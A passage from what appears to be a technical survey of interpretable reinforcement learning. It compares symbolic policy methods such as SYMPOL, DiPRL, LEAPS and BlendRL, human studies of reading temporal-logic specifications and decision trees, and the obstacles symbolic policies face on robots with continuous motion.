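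GPT-4o wrote the predicates, their Python functions and the rules. The researchers deliberately didn't tell it that the player can punch monkeys, shoot enemies in Seaquest or jump over barrels in Donkey Kong, so the network had to learn these skills. In the table, 0 is the score of random play and 100 that of a human:

| Game | Network (PPO) | Network (DQN) | NUDGE | SCoBots | BlendRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
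| Kangaroo | 26 | 98 | 112 | 150 | 474 |
| Seaquest | 15 | 61 | −4 | 52 | 95 |
| Donkey Kong | 28 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 48 |

Papers use different human scores to calculate these percentages. In the same comparison, INSIGHT reaches 58 percent in Seaquest, but its 2,666 points are only 13 percent of the human score that Luo and colleagues used. Measured against that score, BlendRL would reach about a fifth of human level. It leads the other agents whichever human score is used.

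In Seaquest, the neural agent trained with PPO learned to shoot sharks but never surfaced for air. BlendRL used rules to surface and a neural network to shoot. But the network's share of control grew during training, as the agent survived long enough to meet more enemies. The rules, which are the readable part of the policy, therefore have less influence in the hardest parts of the game.

### Training a decision tree without softening it

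Hardening a soft decision tree lowers its return because it changes the tree's outputs. Suppose a tree tests whether a speed is at least 1.2, with a motor command of +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". At a speed of 1.5, the soft test might give "yes" a weight of 0.57 and "no" a weight of 0.43, so the soft tree outputs 0.57 − 0.43 = 0.14. The hardened tree outputs 1, a much stronger command that was not tested during training. Soft trees also usually combine several variables in each test, and hardening keeps only one.

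SYMPOL, from *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2025), rounds the 0.57 to 1 during training as well, so the agent acts with the hard tree from the start. When the algorithm computes the gradient, it ignores the rounding and uses the slope of the soft test. This makes the gradient approximate, but people read the same tree that earned the reward during training. ESPL uses the same approximation to decide which connections stay in an equation.

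Hard trees are difficult to train because a change to the top test can send many states down different paths. SYMPOL therefore collects more experience between updates as training proceeds, up to 128 times the initial amount. A neural network estimates the value of each state during training but is not part of the finished policy.

The table shows average returns over 25 test episodes. The copied trees had a maximum depth of 8.

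| Task | Network | Soft tree | Soft tree, hardened | Tree copied from network | SYMPOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 500 | 128 | 476 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −72 | −77 | −205 | −75 | −80 |
| Mountain car | 95 | −4 | −10 | 96 | 94 |
| Pendulum | −191 | −310 | −1,343 | −854 | −323 |
| LunarLander | 241 | −124 | −221 | −150 | −57 |

SYMPOL avoids the loss from hardening, but that does not guarantee a good policy. In LunarLander, its tree was the best of the four but still far below the network. Marton and colleagues note that trees with one variable per test may not suit tasks that model physical relationships. Such trees suit grid worlds better, where the inputs are categories such as "wall" and "lava". In one maze with a gap in a wall of lava, SYMPOL scored 0.953 and the network 0.760.

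After redundant branches were removed, SYMPOL's trees averaged 50.5 nodes, compared with 291.6 for the copied trees in the table. A tree of about 50 nodes is small enough to print, though a person would still need time to follow it.

### Softening the structure of a program

A tree of fixed depth has a known number of tests, whereas a program search must also decide how many branches the program needs. Qiu and Zhu (2022), in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning without Oracles*, treat this as another choice to soften. Their language has two patterns:

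```
program = controller
program = if condition then controller else program
```

Each "if" condition in the program compares a weighted sum of the state variables with 0. A controller can be a formula, a PID controller or a mixture of ready-made skills. Wherever the program could stop or add another "if", the algorithm gives both options a probability and averages their outputs. Training alternates between adjusting the numbers in the program and adjusting these probabilities. The algorithm then keeps the most probable structure and trains its numbers once more. It doesn't use a teacher, although in one robot maze the program chose among skills that were neural networks.

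Keeping only the most probable structure discards everything the other structures contributed. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *DiPRL*, measured this loss. The table gives average returns over three training runs:

| Task | Soft program | After choosing one structure | After retraining | DiPRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | −172.5 | −178.6 | −171.8 | −110.8 |
| DoorKey | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
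| Half-Cheetah with hurdles | 250 | −849 | −444 | 724 |
| Ant in a cross-shaped maze | 363 | −506 | −224 | 220 |

DiPRL adds a penalty for uncertainty about the structure, which it measures by the entropy

H = −Σ p ln p

where p is the probability of each structure. If three structures have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, H is 1.03, and choosing the first discards half of the total probability. With 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, H is 0.11 and the choice discards only 2 percent. The discarded share can never exceed H. An automatic setting keeps the penalty weak at first, so the search can try several structures, and strengthens it later.

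This limits only the loss from choosing a structure. The conditions are also soft during training, and making them sharp can still change the actions. The search over structures is also small, because programs in this language differ in structure only by the length of their chain of "if" statements. The experiments set a maximum depth of six, which leaves six possible structures.

On cart-pole, DiPRL found a program with one condition and a perfect return of 500:

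```
if -0.16 - 0.31x - 2.1v - 6.6θ - 2.3ω > 0:  push left
else:                                        push right
```

It includes the cart's position x and speed v, with the same signs as in the repaired cart-pole equation, so it should also stop the cart from drifting. The constant shifts the resting point, where the sum is zero with the pole upright and everything still, to x = −0.16 / 0.31, about half a unit left of the centre.

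DiPRL reached 260 in LunarLander, while SYMPOL's trees averaged −57. The two studies had different training set-ups, but DiPRL's conditions combine several variables, which probably helps with physical tasks, though it makes each condition harder to read. The older method of Qiu and Zhu reached 257, so choosing one structure does not always lower the score. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their language has no loops and that nobody has yet tested whether people understand its programs better.

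### Searching over whole programs

*Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduces LEAPS, which learns policies as programs built around loops and was developed for the grid world Karel. The programs can use "while", "repeat" and "if", five actions such as moving and turning left, and five perceptions such as whether the way ahead is clear. A program runs through the episode instead of restarting at every step, so its current line serves as a simple memory.

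Changing one word of such a program can ruin it. LEAPS therefore searches a space of vectors in which neighbouring points stand for programs with similar behaviour:

1. It generates 50,000 random programs, unrelated to any task, of which 35,000 serve for training.
2. One network turns each program into a vector, and another turns the vector back into a program. Training rewards the pair for recovering both the text and the behaviour. "Repeat twice: move" and "move, move" should have nearby vectors because they do the same thing.
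3. For a new task, LEAPS draws a set of vectors, converts them into programs and runs them.
4. It shifts the next draw towards the vectors with the highest returns, and repeats steps 3 and 4.

The vectors can be reused, so a new task requires repeating only steps 3 and 4. However, the search depends on what the random programs contained, and none was longer than 44 words and symbols. *Hierarchical Programmatic Reinforcement Learning via Learning to Compose Programs* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) builds on LEAPS by combining several programs into a longer one.

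ProRL needs neither a collection of programs nor a teacher. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, designed it for factory scheduling, where each job has to pass through several machines and the aim is to finish the last job early. ProRL changes a random part of a program, tunes the numbers with Bayesian optimisation, which uses past results to choose the next values to try, and keeps the best program. One result was:

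```
if 1.00 + 0.79 LD - 0.84 AM + 1.20 AO - 0.84 JD - 1.84 ST > 0:
    take the job with the most work remaining
else if -1.11 - 0.24 LD + 1.66 AM + 1.35 AO - 1.98 JD + 1.46 ST > 0:
    take the job with the fewest operations remaining
else:
    take the operation with the shortest processing time
```

AM is the share of machines that are free, and AO is the share of operations that are available. The other three measure how evenly the work is spread. Factories already use all three scheduling rules, so a planner would recognise every possible decision, but would still have to weigh five quantities to predict which rule applies.

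With only 100 episodes, ProRL produced better schedules than the standard rules and neural methods. On large problems it came close to or beat a specialised solver that had an hour per problem. Much of this efficiency probably comes from choosing among five good rules instead of learning to schedule from nothing.

### Policies written by language models

A language model can supply the structure that is hard to find with these searches. In NEXUS, a language model reads the game manual and proposes neural skills, a reward for each skill and rules for choosing among them. Emunds and colleagues compared three ways of choosing a skill. The first uses only the rules, whose conditions never overlap, so a reader can trace each decision to a single rule. The second uses a neural network. In the third, several rules can apply at once, for example when oxygen is low and an enemy is near, and a network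 picks among the skills they allow.

In Seaquest, ordinary agents concentrated on shooting, while all the NEXUS agents, including the version with no written rules, learned the proposed skills more evenly. The separate rewards must therefore account for most of the effect. These rewards also define the skills the researchers measured, which favours NEXUS in the comparison. The written rules mainly make the choice of skill readable.

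Language models can also revise a policy using its return. The breadth-first search program for the sparse maze came from FunSearch, which repeatedly prompts a language model, here Qwen 2.5-Coder, to improve the best programs found so far. Rajabpour and colleagues report that the program had a perfect return of 1.00 on both the 20-by-20 training mazes and 100-by-100 mazes, while a network with memory averaged 0.09 and 0.11. But the program's result comes from a single run, and its assumption about jumping between cells makes the comparison uneven.

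For simple control tasks, the most successful approach so far has a language model write the policy's structure and a separate optimiser tune the numbers, as in the controllers described with the equation methods. The results with GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5-Coder are a poor guide to what language models can now write, because both are well behind the models of late 2026.

### Whether programs generalise better than networks

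Many papers on programmatic policies argue that programs generalize better than neural networks to situations not seen in training. Much of the original evidence came from LEAPS in the Karel mazes and from the racing programs described earlier. When Rajabpour and colleagues repeated these experiments with more carefully trained networks, most of the programs' advantage disappeared.

The maze was one of five Karel tasks on which they tested the simple network with a narrow view. The table shows the average return on the small training grids and then on the large grid:

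| Task | LEAPS program | Network with whole grid | Simple network with narrow view |
|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 0.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 0.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.81, 0.21 | 0.32, 0.01 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.29, 0.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.45, 0.00 | 0.90, 0.00 | 0.59, 0.04 |

The simple network did at least as well as the programs on every task. The programs also lost most of their return on two of the five tasks, so writing a policy as a program did not guarantee that it would generalise.

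The racing result depended on the reward. For a car pointing straight along the track, the reward at each step is

speed × (β − distance from the centre line)

With the original β of 1, driving faster increases the reward until the car is one unit from the centre of the track. Lowering β to 0.5 halves that distance, and beyond it the car gets more reward by slowing down. Of the 13 networks that learned the easier training track with β = 0.5, 76 percent finished one unfamiliar track and 69 percent finished another. The four that learned the harder track, Aalborg, were also faster than the programs, both there and on its two test tracks. On Ruudskogen, for example, they averaged 2 minutes 46 seconds per lap, compared with 3 minutes 19 seconds for the programs.

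These figures exclude the networks that never completed their own training track (17 of 30 on the easier track and 11 of 15 on Aalborg). More careful training allowed networks to generalise, but not reliably.

In the parking task, neither programs in the form of state machines nor networks were reliable, and which generalized better depends on the measure. The state machines solved 26 percent of the training positions and 16 percent of the tighter test positions, while the networks solved 86 and 18 percent. The networks' success rate fell much further but was still slightly higher on the test positions. However, two of the state machines solved all 100 test positions, which none of the 15 networks did.

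Rajabpour and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks understate the value of programs, because a suitable network can solve most of them too. They want tests that require structures such as a stack or a queue, which are hard for networks to learn. Their example is the sparse maze, but a fair version would have to make the program move from cell to cell.

Rules about objects may also generalize better to scenes with more objects. NUDGE's agents learned GetOut with one enemy and then played a larger version with five. They scored 3.6, while a neural agent scored −20.9, close to the −22.5 of random play. Both received lists of objects, so difficulty interpreting images doesn't explain the gap. A rule such as "jump if an enemy is close" applies to any number of enemies, whereas an ordinary network has to learn to respond to each enemy in the same way. A network designed to treat all enemies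 alike might do better, but the experiment didn't include one.

BlendRL also kept scoring when the researchers removed the enemies from Kangaroo and Seaquest and the barrels from Donkey Kong, while the neural agent scored 0 in all three games. BlendRL's rules already contained instructions for climbing ladders and collecting divers, so this test compares an agent that was given instructions with one that wasn't.

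A readable policy can still generalise poorly. In the grid world DistShift, the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava never moves. SYMPOL's tree solved it by following the wall and avoiding the lava. When Marton and colleagues moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as did neural agents. The problem was already visible in the tree before this test, which helped the researchers see that the agent needed more varied training. A new tree trained with random positions learned to recognise the goal and solved the task.

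### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it needs | What it produces | What tends to go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft logic (NUDGE, neural DNF-MT) | Predicates; for NUDGE, also a trained network | Weighted or plain rules | Weights are hard to read, and rounding them can change the action |
| Logic mixed with a network (BlendRL) | Objects, predicates and written rules | Rules plus an unreadable network | The network takes over in difficult situations |
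| Directly trained tree (SYMPOL) | Named inputs and large batches of experience | A hard tree with about 50 nodes | One variable per test is too crude for some physical tasks |
| Soft programs (Qiu and Zhu, DiPRL) | A small language without loops | A chain of "if" statements over weighted sums | Choosing one structure can discard useful behaviour |
| Search over whole programs (LEAPS, ProRL) | Many sample programs, or good building blocks | Programs with loops, or rules for choosing among known strategies | The search misses programs unlike its samples or building blocks |
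| Language model | A task description and usually a list of objects | Rules or code | The code may assume abilities that the agent lacks |

SYMPOL is the simplest place to start when the inputs are already categories, since it needs no teacher, rules or conversion. DiPRL is more promising for continuous inputs if the reader can accept weighted sums. Logic suits tasks where the number of objects varies, because one rule can cover every object, but someone still has to supply predicates that work.

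## Checking whether people can read the result

A decision tree with 50 nodes fits on a page, but people may still misjudge what it will do. Researchers usually support the claim that a policy is readable by printing an example. Testing that claim requires giving the policy to people who didn't build it, setting them a task and counting their correct answers.

### Four tests of reading

The right task depends on why someone is reading. The earlier cart-pole program, for example, aims for a lean of 0.05 radians back towards the centre when the cart is more than 1.5 units out.

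| Test | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Predict an action | The cart is at 1.8, and the pole is still and leans left by 0.02. Which way does the program push? | Working alongside an agent, or explaining one decision after an accident |
| Judge whether the policy meets a goal | Can the cart ever leave the track? | Approving a policy before use |
| Find a planted fault | Someone has reversed the sign of one number. Which one? | Debugging and auditing |
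| Edit the policy | Make the cart turn back at 1 unit instead of 1.5. | Adapting a policy to new needs |

The program pushes right in the first example because a lean of −0.02 is still above the target of −0.05. A reader who remembers only "push towards the lean" would get this wrong.

Passing one test of understanding doesn't guarantee passing another. Anyone with a calculator can use the formula 10θ + ω to predict every push, yet the researchers who published it called the system stable even though the formula omits the cart's position and speed. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) notes that action prediction is easy to score but that people can often guess the answer. Action prediction also reveals little about long tasks, in which an agent may take thousands of actions.

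### Can people tell what a specification allows?

The most direct evidence on judging goals comes from signal temporal logic (STL), the notation for timed requirements on measured quantities. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, showed 62 people a grid version of capture the flag. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home without meeting a red player, and the red players never moved. Each participant saw 30 pairs of a starting position and an STL specification, and had to choose one of three answers:

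- Every plan that satisfies the specification wins.
- No plan can satisfy it.
- Some plans satisfy it but lose.

Suppose a specification requires blue to stay two squares from red and reach the flag within 20 steps. This doesn't guarantee a win, even though it's easy to imagine a winning plan that meets both requirements, because a player who reaches the flag and stays there also meets them.

The participants answered 45 percent of the questions correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three options would give 33 percent. Half the specifications guaranteed a win, so always choosing that answer would have scored 50 percent on average.

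Participants also leaned towards approval, so they were usually right about specifications that guaranteed a win and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. For anyone approving a robot, wrongful approval is the more dangerous error because it lets unsafe specifications through.

Each participant saw some specifications as raw formulas, some translated into indented English and some drawn as decision trees. The format made no significant difference to accuracy, though participants preferred the English. Familiarity with formal methods helped a little. The 13 participants who knew the field well were very confident, regardless of whether their answers were correct.

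Siu and colleagues also searched a publication database for work from 2012 to 2022 that called temporal logic interpretable, explainable or transparent. Of the 38 papers they found, 25 made a claim about people understanding specifications. None of the 25 had tested that claim on anyone other than the paper's own authors.

In a follow-up experiment, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve people's answers by making them work through examples. They recruited 55 people for a similar game with two possible answers, valid and invalid. One group just answered. The other two groups first had to draw paths that satisfied the specification, either three winning paths to support "valid" or one losing path to support "invalid". For one of these two groups, software checked that the paths satisfied the specification.

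| Group | Correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Draw paths | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Draw paths, with software checks | 67% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65 percent, against 50 percent for guessing, and the groups did not differ significantly. But after the researchers excluded people who gave up, each group had only 13 to 15 members. An experiment of this size can reliably detect only differences of about 16 points or more, so drawing paths could have a smaller but useful effect that went undetected.

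The two scores are hard to compare because the number of options differs. If people knew some answers and guessed evenly on the rest, 45 percent with three options would mean they knew about 18 percent, and 65 percent with two options would mean they knew 30 percent. This is only a rough comparison, since Siu's participants did not guess evenly. Hurley's formulas had 43 to 97 symbols and Siu's had 17 to 49, so easier formulas don't explain Hurley's higher score.

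Drawing paths also has a weakness, because three winning paths don't show that every path wins. Many participants who wrongly approved a specification had drawn correct winning examples. One participant used a better method, which was to imagine that the robot wanted to get caught and look for a way it could.

### Common mistakes in temporal logic

People also misread much smaller formulas. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied linear temporal logic (LTL), the version without measured quantities. They asked students and researchers to translate short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas.

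| Group | Errors in reading | Errors in writing |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students who thought aloud | 24% | 47% |

People often misunderstand "until". In LTL, "A until B" requires B to happen eventually, but half of the 57 students showed signs of believing that A could go on forever. In the coffee task, a reader who believes this would think "break nothing until you have the coffee" allows an agent that never fetches any coffee.

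When writing formulas, people most often left out "always". Without "always" in front, the formula "if the alarm sounds, leave in the next step" applies only to the first moment of an episode, so an agent rewarded for satisfying it has no reason to respond to an alarm at step 50.

Some of the writing errors came from reasonable readings of ambiguous English. Even so, the results suggest that a designer should check a new formula against a few example runs, including one that ought to fail. Greenman and colleagues also offer a free online tutor for practising LTL.

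### Whether the results apply to policies

A defender of symbolic policies can reply that these experiments tested something harder than reading a policy. Someone reading an STL specification has to consider the many behaviours it allows. A deterministic policy gives one action in each state, so a reader can follow one branch of a decision tree and ignore the rest.

This is a good reply for action prediction but a weaker one for approval. To know that a policy always wins, a reader has to consider every starting state and every random event. In the toy Pong game, a tree that had won every test game could still lose, and it took a constraint solver to find out. The STL results apply fairly directly to symbolic rewards, because a reward formula also leaves the agent free to choose among many behaviours.

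### Experiments with trees and programs

A few experiments have tested whether people can read the policies themselves. *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (2023) describes one design, in which people see a self-driving car's policy as a decision tree, a program of "if" and "else" statements, or text. The text has two versions, a basic one generated from a template and one modified to sound more natural.

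*Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) reports results for the same formats. People predicted the car's actions significantly better with the tree than with either text, even after the researchers took their confidence into account, yet they preferred to use the text. But people with little computing experience predicted actions better with the modified text than with the tree or the program. A team should test the people who will use the policy, since results from programmers may not apply to them.

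Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, tested whether a readable policy helps people work with an agent. Fifty people played Overcooked-AI, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. They played four rounds in each of two kitchens, with ten people in each of five groups:

- One group could edit the agent's decision tree between rounds.
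- Another saw the tree after the agent had retrained itself on their play.
- A third saw a fixed tree.
- A fourth played with the same fixed tree but never saw it.
- The last group played with a neural network.

Comparing the third and fourth groups isolates the effect of seeing the policy, which made no measurable difference to the score. The trees had only two or three leaves, so their size can't explain this. The players may have failed to read the tree, or they may have understood it perfectly and found nothing in it that helped them cook. Team scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

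In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, people who could edit the tree scored significantly higher than those who only saw it, but in the other kitchen they did not. People already familiar with decision trees improved more over the rounds in the optional-cooperation kitchen.

The neural partner scored significantly higher than every tree group in one kitchen, and higher than all but the editing group in the other. It already had an advantage before the experiment, averaging 295 points with a simulated partner in the optional-cooperation kitchen, compared with 171 for the tree. A simple hand-written strategy scored 408, so the training methods for both kinds of partner left much room for improvement.

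Work from 2026 still does not test whether people can read the result. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write two connected trees for the same cooking game, one to predict what the human partner will do and the other to choose the agent's action. People scored higher with this agent than with two simplified versions of it. But the experiment measured the joint score, which an unreadable agent could also have raised. In their paper on factory scheduling, Hu and colleagues support their claim of readability with a printed program and ChatGPT-4.1's explanation of it.

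### Substitutes for human tests

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often use cheaper measures. The simplest is to ask people how clear a policy seems, as with the 0-to-5 ratings of equations described earlier. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) found in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* that such ratings can be useless. They trained Ms. Pacman agents with four different goals, such as eating dots or losing a life quickly, and asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from an explanation.

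People answered 53 percent of questions correctly when shown a video of the agent in a similar situation, compared with 25 percent for guessing. They answered 35 percent correctly with a forecast of the agent's rewards, 29 percent with a sentence about its next action, and 23 percent with a saliency map. None of these explanations was a symbolic policy. For all four, people's ratings of how easy the explanation was and how well they understood it did not correlate with their accuracy. With the sentences about the next action, more confident answers were less likely to be correct.

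Other measures use only the policy. Kohler and colleagues rewrite every policy as a plain sequence of Python operations, then measure how long the program takes to choose an action and how many bytes it occupies. Running time is a proxy for the effort of working out one action, and size for the effort of reading the whole policy. The two measures can rank policies in opposite orders. A balanced tree with 127 tests needs seven comparisons to reach an action, but a reader has to look at all 127 to know the whole policy. Trees therefore run faster than small neural networks but could be larger.

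Both measures support the idea that a policy can be easy to use but hard to take in as a whole. However, they miss other things that affect how easily people can read a policy. A person takes much longer to multiply two decimals than to compare them, while a computer does both at almost the same speed. Renaming "pole angle" to "s3" makes a program shorter but harder to understand. A formula with few operations can still be misread, as with the PixelCopter reward, whose 22 operations mostly cancelled out.

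In both STL studies, neither the number of symbols in a formula nor its depth of nesting significantly predicted whether people answered correctly. The formulas had only two to five levels of nesting, so much larger differences might still matter. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* uses measures of this kind more cautiously, accepting a simplification only if a statistical test shows that the return has not become meaningfully worse. Researchers still have to test whether people find the smaller tree easier to understand.

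Timing people as they work out actions by hand is closer to a real test, if someone also checks their answers. In the Ms. Pacman study, people spent about as long on wrong answers as on right ones for three of the four explanations. Time measures effort, so it is most useful for comparing formats that people read with equal accuracy.

Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, replaced the human reader with a language model. Their score works as follows:

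1. GPT-4 describes a program in ordinary language, without explaining it line by line.
2. Another copy of GPT-4 checks the description for programming jargon.
3. A third copy tries to rebuild the program from the description alone, five times.
4. The score is the similarity in behaviour between the original and the best of the five attempts.

The score was 1 for ten ordinary C programs and 0 for deliberately obscure programs that solved the same problems. The researchers then took 20 policies for MicroRTS, a strategy game, and added lines that did nothing. The rebuilt programs chose the same action as the originals 94.5 percent of the time with no added lines, 86.6 percent with ten, and 73.2 percent with 23.

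The last figure is lower than it looks, because a different program picked at random from the same set matched the original 73.3 percent of the time. The score is therefore very sensitive to useless lines. But policies are rarely unreadable because of useless lines, so the experiment doesn't show that the score can tell whether a tree is more readable than a weighted sum.

Bashir and colleagues themselves warn that the model may use knowledge of a game that the intended reader lacks, and they advise against training a system to maximise the score. As models improve, a high score would also become weaker evidence that people can read a program, because a model stronger than GPT-4 could probably describe and rebuild many programs that people find baffling.

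### Explanations written by language models

A generated explanation can be pleasant to read but wrong about the policy. For example, the first condition in the factory scheduling program includes the terms 1.20 AO and −1.84 ST. If AO varies by 0.5 between typical states and ST by only 0.05, AO changes the sum by 0.6 and ST by about 0.09, so AO has far more influence on the decision. A language model might still generate an explanation that ST matters most because it has the largest weight.

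The descriptions that Bashir and colleagues print include examples of both vagueness and omission. For an obscure C program, GPT-4 wrote neat, numbered steps about items marked "greater than normal", a phrase with no clear meaning. For a MicroRTS policy, it left out that a nested loop gives training workers top priority. The rebuilt program also lost this priority, but it behaved the same in the test games because the player did not yet have the resources for anything that competed with workers. On a map with more starting resources, the two programs might play differently.

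Even an accurate translation into English can mislead. Hurley and colleagues left English versions out of their experiment because earlier studies had found that people interpret them as they would everyday speech. In conversation, "open the gripper if the cup is above the shelf" often suggests that the gripper should otherwise stay closed, but the logical rule doesn't specify what the gripper should do when the cup isn't above the shelf.

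Generated text is safest as a guide to the policy, with each claim linked to the line it describes. Software can check many of the claims. If the text says that the cart-pole policy keeps the cart near the centre, a simulation with a moving cart will show whether it does. Another check is to rebuild the policy from the text. A poor match with the original suggests that the text left something out, but this check doesn't show whether people understand the text.

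### The Pong agents that watched the wrong object

When Delfosse and colleagues read the decision trees of their SCoBots agents in Pong, they found a fault that good scores had hidden. The agents relied on the height of the opponent's paddle instead of the ball's. The computer-controlled opponent follows the ball, so its paddle is usually at almost the same height as the ball. An agent that copies the opponent's movements therefore plays well.

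Neural agents had the same weakness. When the researchers hid the opponent in Pong, a neural agent that had been winning could no longer even catch the ball. The neural agents' saliency maps had looked sensible for the game, since they highlighted the ball and the paddles.

The repair was simple because the SCoBots policy receives a list of named objects. The researchers removed the opponent from the list and retrained the agent. The agent then had to follow the ball, and hiding the opponent could no longer affect it.

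This is a strong example of what readable inputs make possible, but it doesn't show how often reading works. The readers had built the system and knew the game well. They also tested the strange-looking rule by hiding the opponent, which confirmed that the rule had real consequences. Elsewhere, experts have overlooked faults in their own short policies and rewards, including the reward machine with a loop that an agent could exploit.

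### A test that a team could run

A team can combine the four tests in a single study:

1. **Choose the readers and the use.** Recruit people who resemble the eventual users and did not help to build the policy. An operator may need only the prediction test, while an auditor needs the goal and fault tests. Set the pass marks before collecting any answers.

2. **Form comparison groups.** Every group watches the same recordings of the agent. One group also gets the policy, and another gets the recordings alone. If the product will include generated explanations, a third group gets the text without the policy. Teach everyone the notation and give them practice questions with answers.

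3. **Test prediction.** Show about 30 states and ask for the action in each. Include ordinary states, rare ones and pairs that lie just either side of a threshold. Balance the correct answers, so that nobody can do well by always choosing the same action. For a continuous motor command, decide in advance how close an answer has to be.

4. **Test judgement of a goal.** Prepare several versions of the policy, half of which meet a stated goal. Establish the truth by formal verification where possible, and otherwise by simulating many different starts. Ask anyone who rejects a policy to describe a situation in which it fails. Report wrong approvals and wrong rejections separately, because a reader who approves everything will still score 50 percent.

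5. **Test fault-finding.** Plant one realistic fault in half of a new set of policies, such as a reversed sign, a swapped variable or a predicate whose name doesn't match what it measures. Leave the other half unchanged. Readers have to say whether there is a fault and point to it.

6. **Test editing.** Ask for a specific change in behaviour, then run the edited policy. Check that it makes the requested change, keeps an acceptable return and behaves as before in situations that the request didn't mention.

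7. **Record time and confidence, but don't count them as understanding.** Confidence is most useful for finding readers who are sure of wrong answers. These are the people most likely to approve a faulty policy.

8. **Use enough questions and people.** With ten questions and an average of 65 percent, luck alone produces a spread of about 15 points between people, which is all the variation that Hurley and colleagues observed. Thirty questions reduce this to about 9 points. If the spread is 15 points, a team needs about 36 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point difference.

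Readers who will have a simulator or verification tool at work should also have it in the test. The team can then measure whether people and software together catch the policy's faults, which is what matters when someone has to approve it.

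## Applying the methods to robots with continuous motion

A cart-pole policy takes four numbers as input and controls one motor. A four-legged robot has about a dozen motors that need new commands many times a second, and its inputs include the angle and speed of every joint. Symbolic methods are hard to apply to such robots for several reasons, and solving one problem often leaves the others unsolved.

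### Many inputs

Extra inputs are hardest on decision trees. Suppose the correct command is the sum of d inputs, each between −1 and 1, and the tree may be wrong by at most e. Each leaf of an ordinary tree covers a box of input values and gives a single command. Within the box, the sum varies by the total length of the sides, so this total can be at most 2e. For a given total, a box has the largest volume when all its sides are equal. Each side is then 2e/d long and the volume is (2e/d)^d. The leaves together have to fill a volume of 2^d, so the tree needs at least

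2^d ÷ (2e/d)^d = (d/e)^d

leaves. With e = 0.05, the number grows as follows:

| Inputs | Minimum number of leaves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 1,600 |
| 3 | 216,000 |
| 4 | about 41 million |

Some of this growth comes from keeping the permitted error at 0.05 while the range of the sum widens. But even if the permitted error grows in proportion to the number of inputs, four inputs need at least 160,000 leaves. The linear formula s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ solves the same problem exactly.

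A real robot visits only part of the input space, so the tree can be much smaller. If the four inputs always rise and fall together, the tree can test just one of them and needs 80 leaves. Walking is a little like this, because the joints repeat nearly the same cycle at every stride. This is probably why VIPER could copy the 17-input Half-Cheetah controller with 9,757 nodes, when the bound for a sum of 17 inputs is about 10⁴³ leaves. A push or a slope takes the robot out of its usual cycle and into states for which the tree may have no suitable leaf.

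Linear formulas become hard to read as inputs are added, even though they stay small compared with neural networks. A linear formula for controlling a robot with 300 inputs and 20 motors has 6,000 weights, far too many for a person to follow. Looking only at the largest weights doesn't help much, because many small terms can together outweigh a large one. If 300 terms each add or subtract 0.1 roughly at random, their total is typically about 1.7 in size, more than a single term of 1.

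The weights are also misleading when inputs are correlated. Suppose a robot measures both the angle of its hip and the tilt of its thigh, which are nearly equal while the body is level. The formulas 5 × hip − 4.8 × thigh and hip − 0.8 × thigh then give almost the same command, but only the first would make a reader think that the hip has a huge influence. The two formulas give very different commands only when the body tips over.

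### Motors, contact, cameras and trials

Every extra motor multiplies the number of possible commands. A tree that chooses among five settings for each of 12 motors has 5¹², or about 244 million, combinations to choose from. Using one tree per motor avoids this, but the reader then has 12 trees whose effects combine only through the movement of the body. Searches for equations have the same difficulty, so DSP looks for a two-legged robot's formulas one at a time instead of searching 10¹⁸⁵ combinations.

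Motors also need smooth commands. If a tree sets the knee angle to 0.2 when a sensor reading is below a threshold and to 0.6 when it is above, noise near the threshold makes the leg jerk back and forth. Adding leaves makes the steps smaller but the tree longer. Most equations are smooth, so they avoid these jumps.

Contact also causes trouble for equations. When a foot lands, the forces on the leg change almost instantly, and a rule that suited the leg in the air may be wrong on the ground. A robot with four feet has 16 combinations of feet on and off the ground. This may partly explain why equations fell furthest behind neural policies on Hopper, where DSP reached 77 percent of the neural return, but it can't be the whole reason, because equations did well on BipedalWalker, which also involves footfalls. Symbolic rewards have had similar trouble. LISR's were enough by themselves in two small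 games but not on simulated robots.

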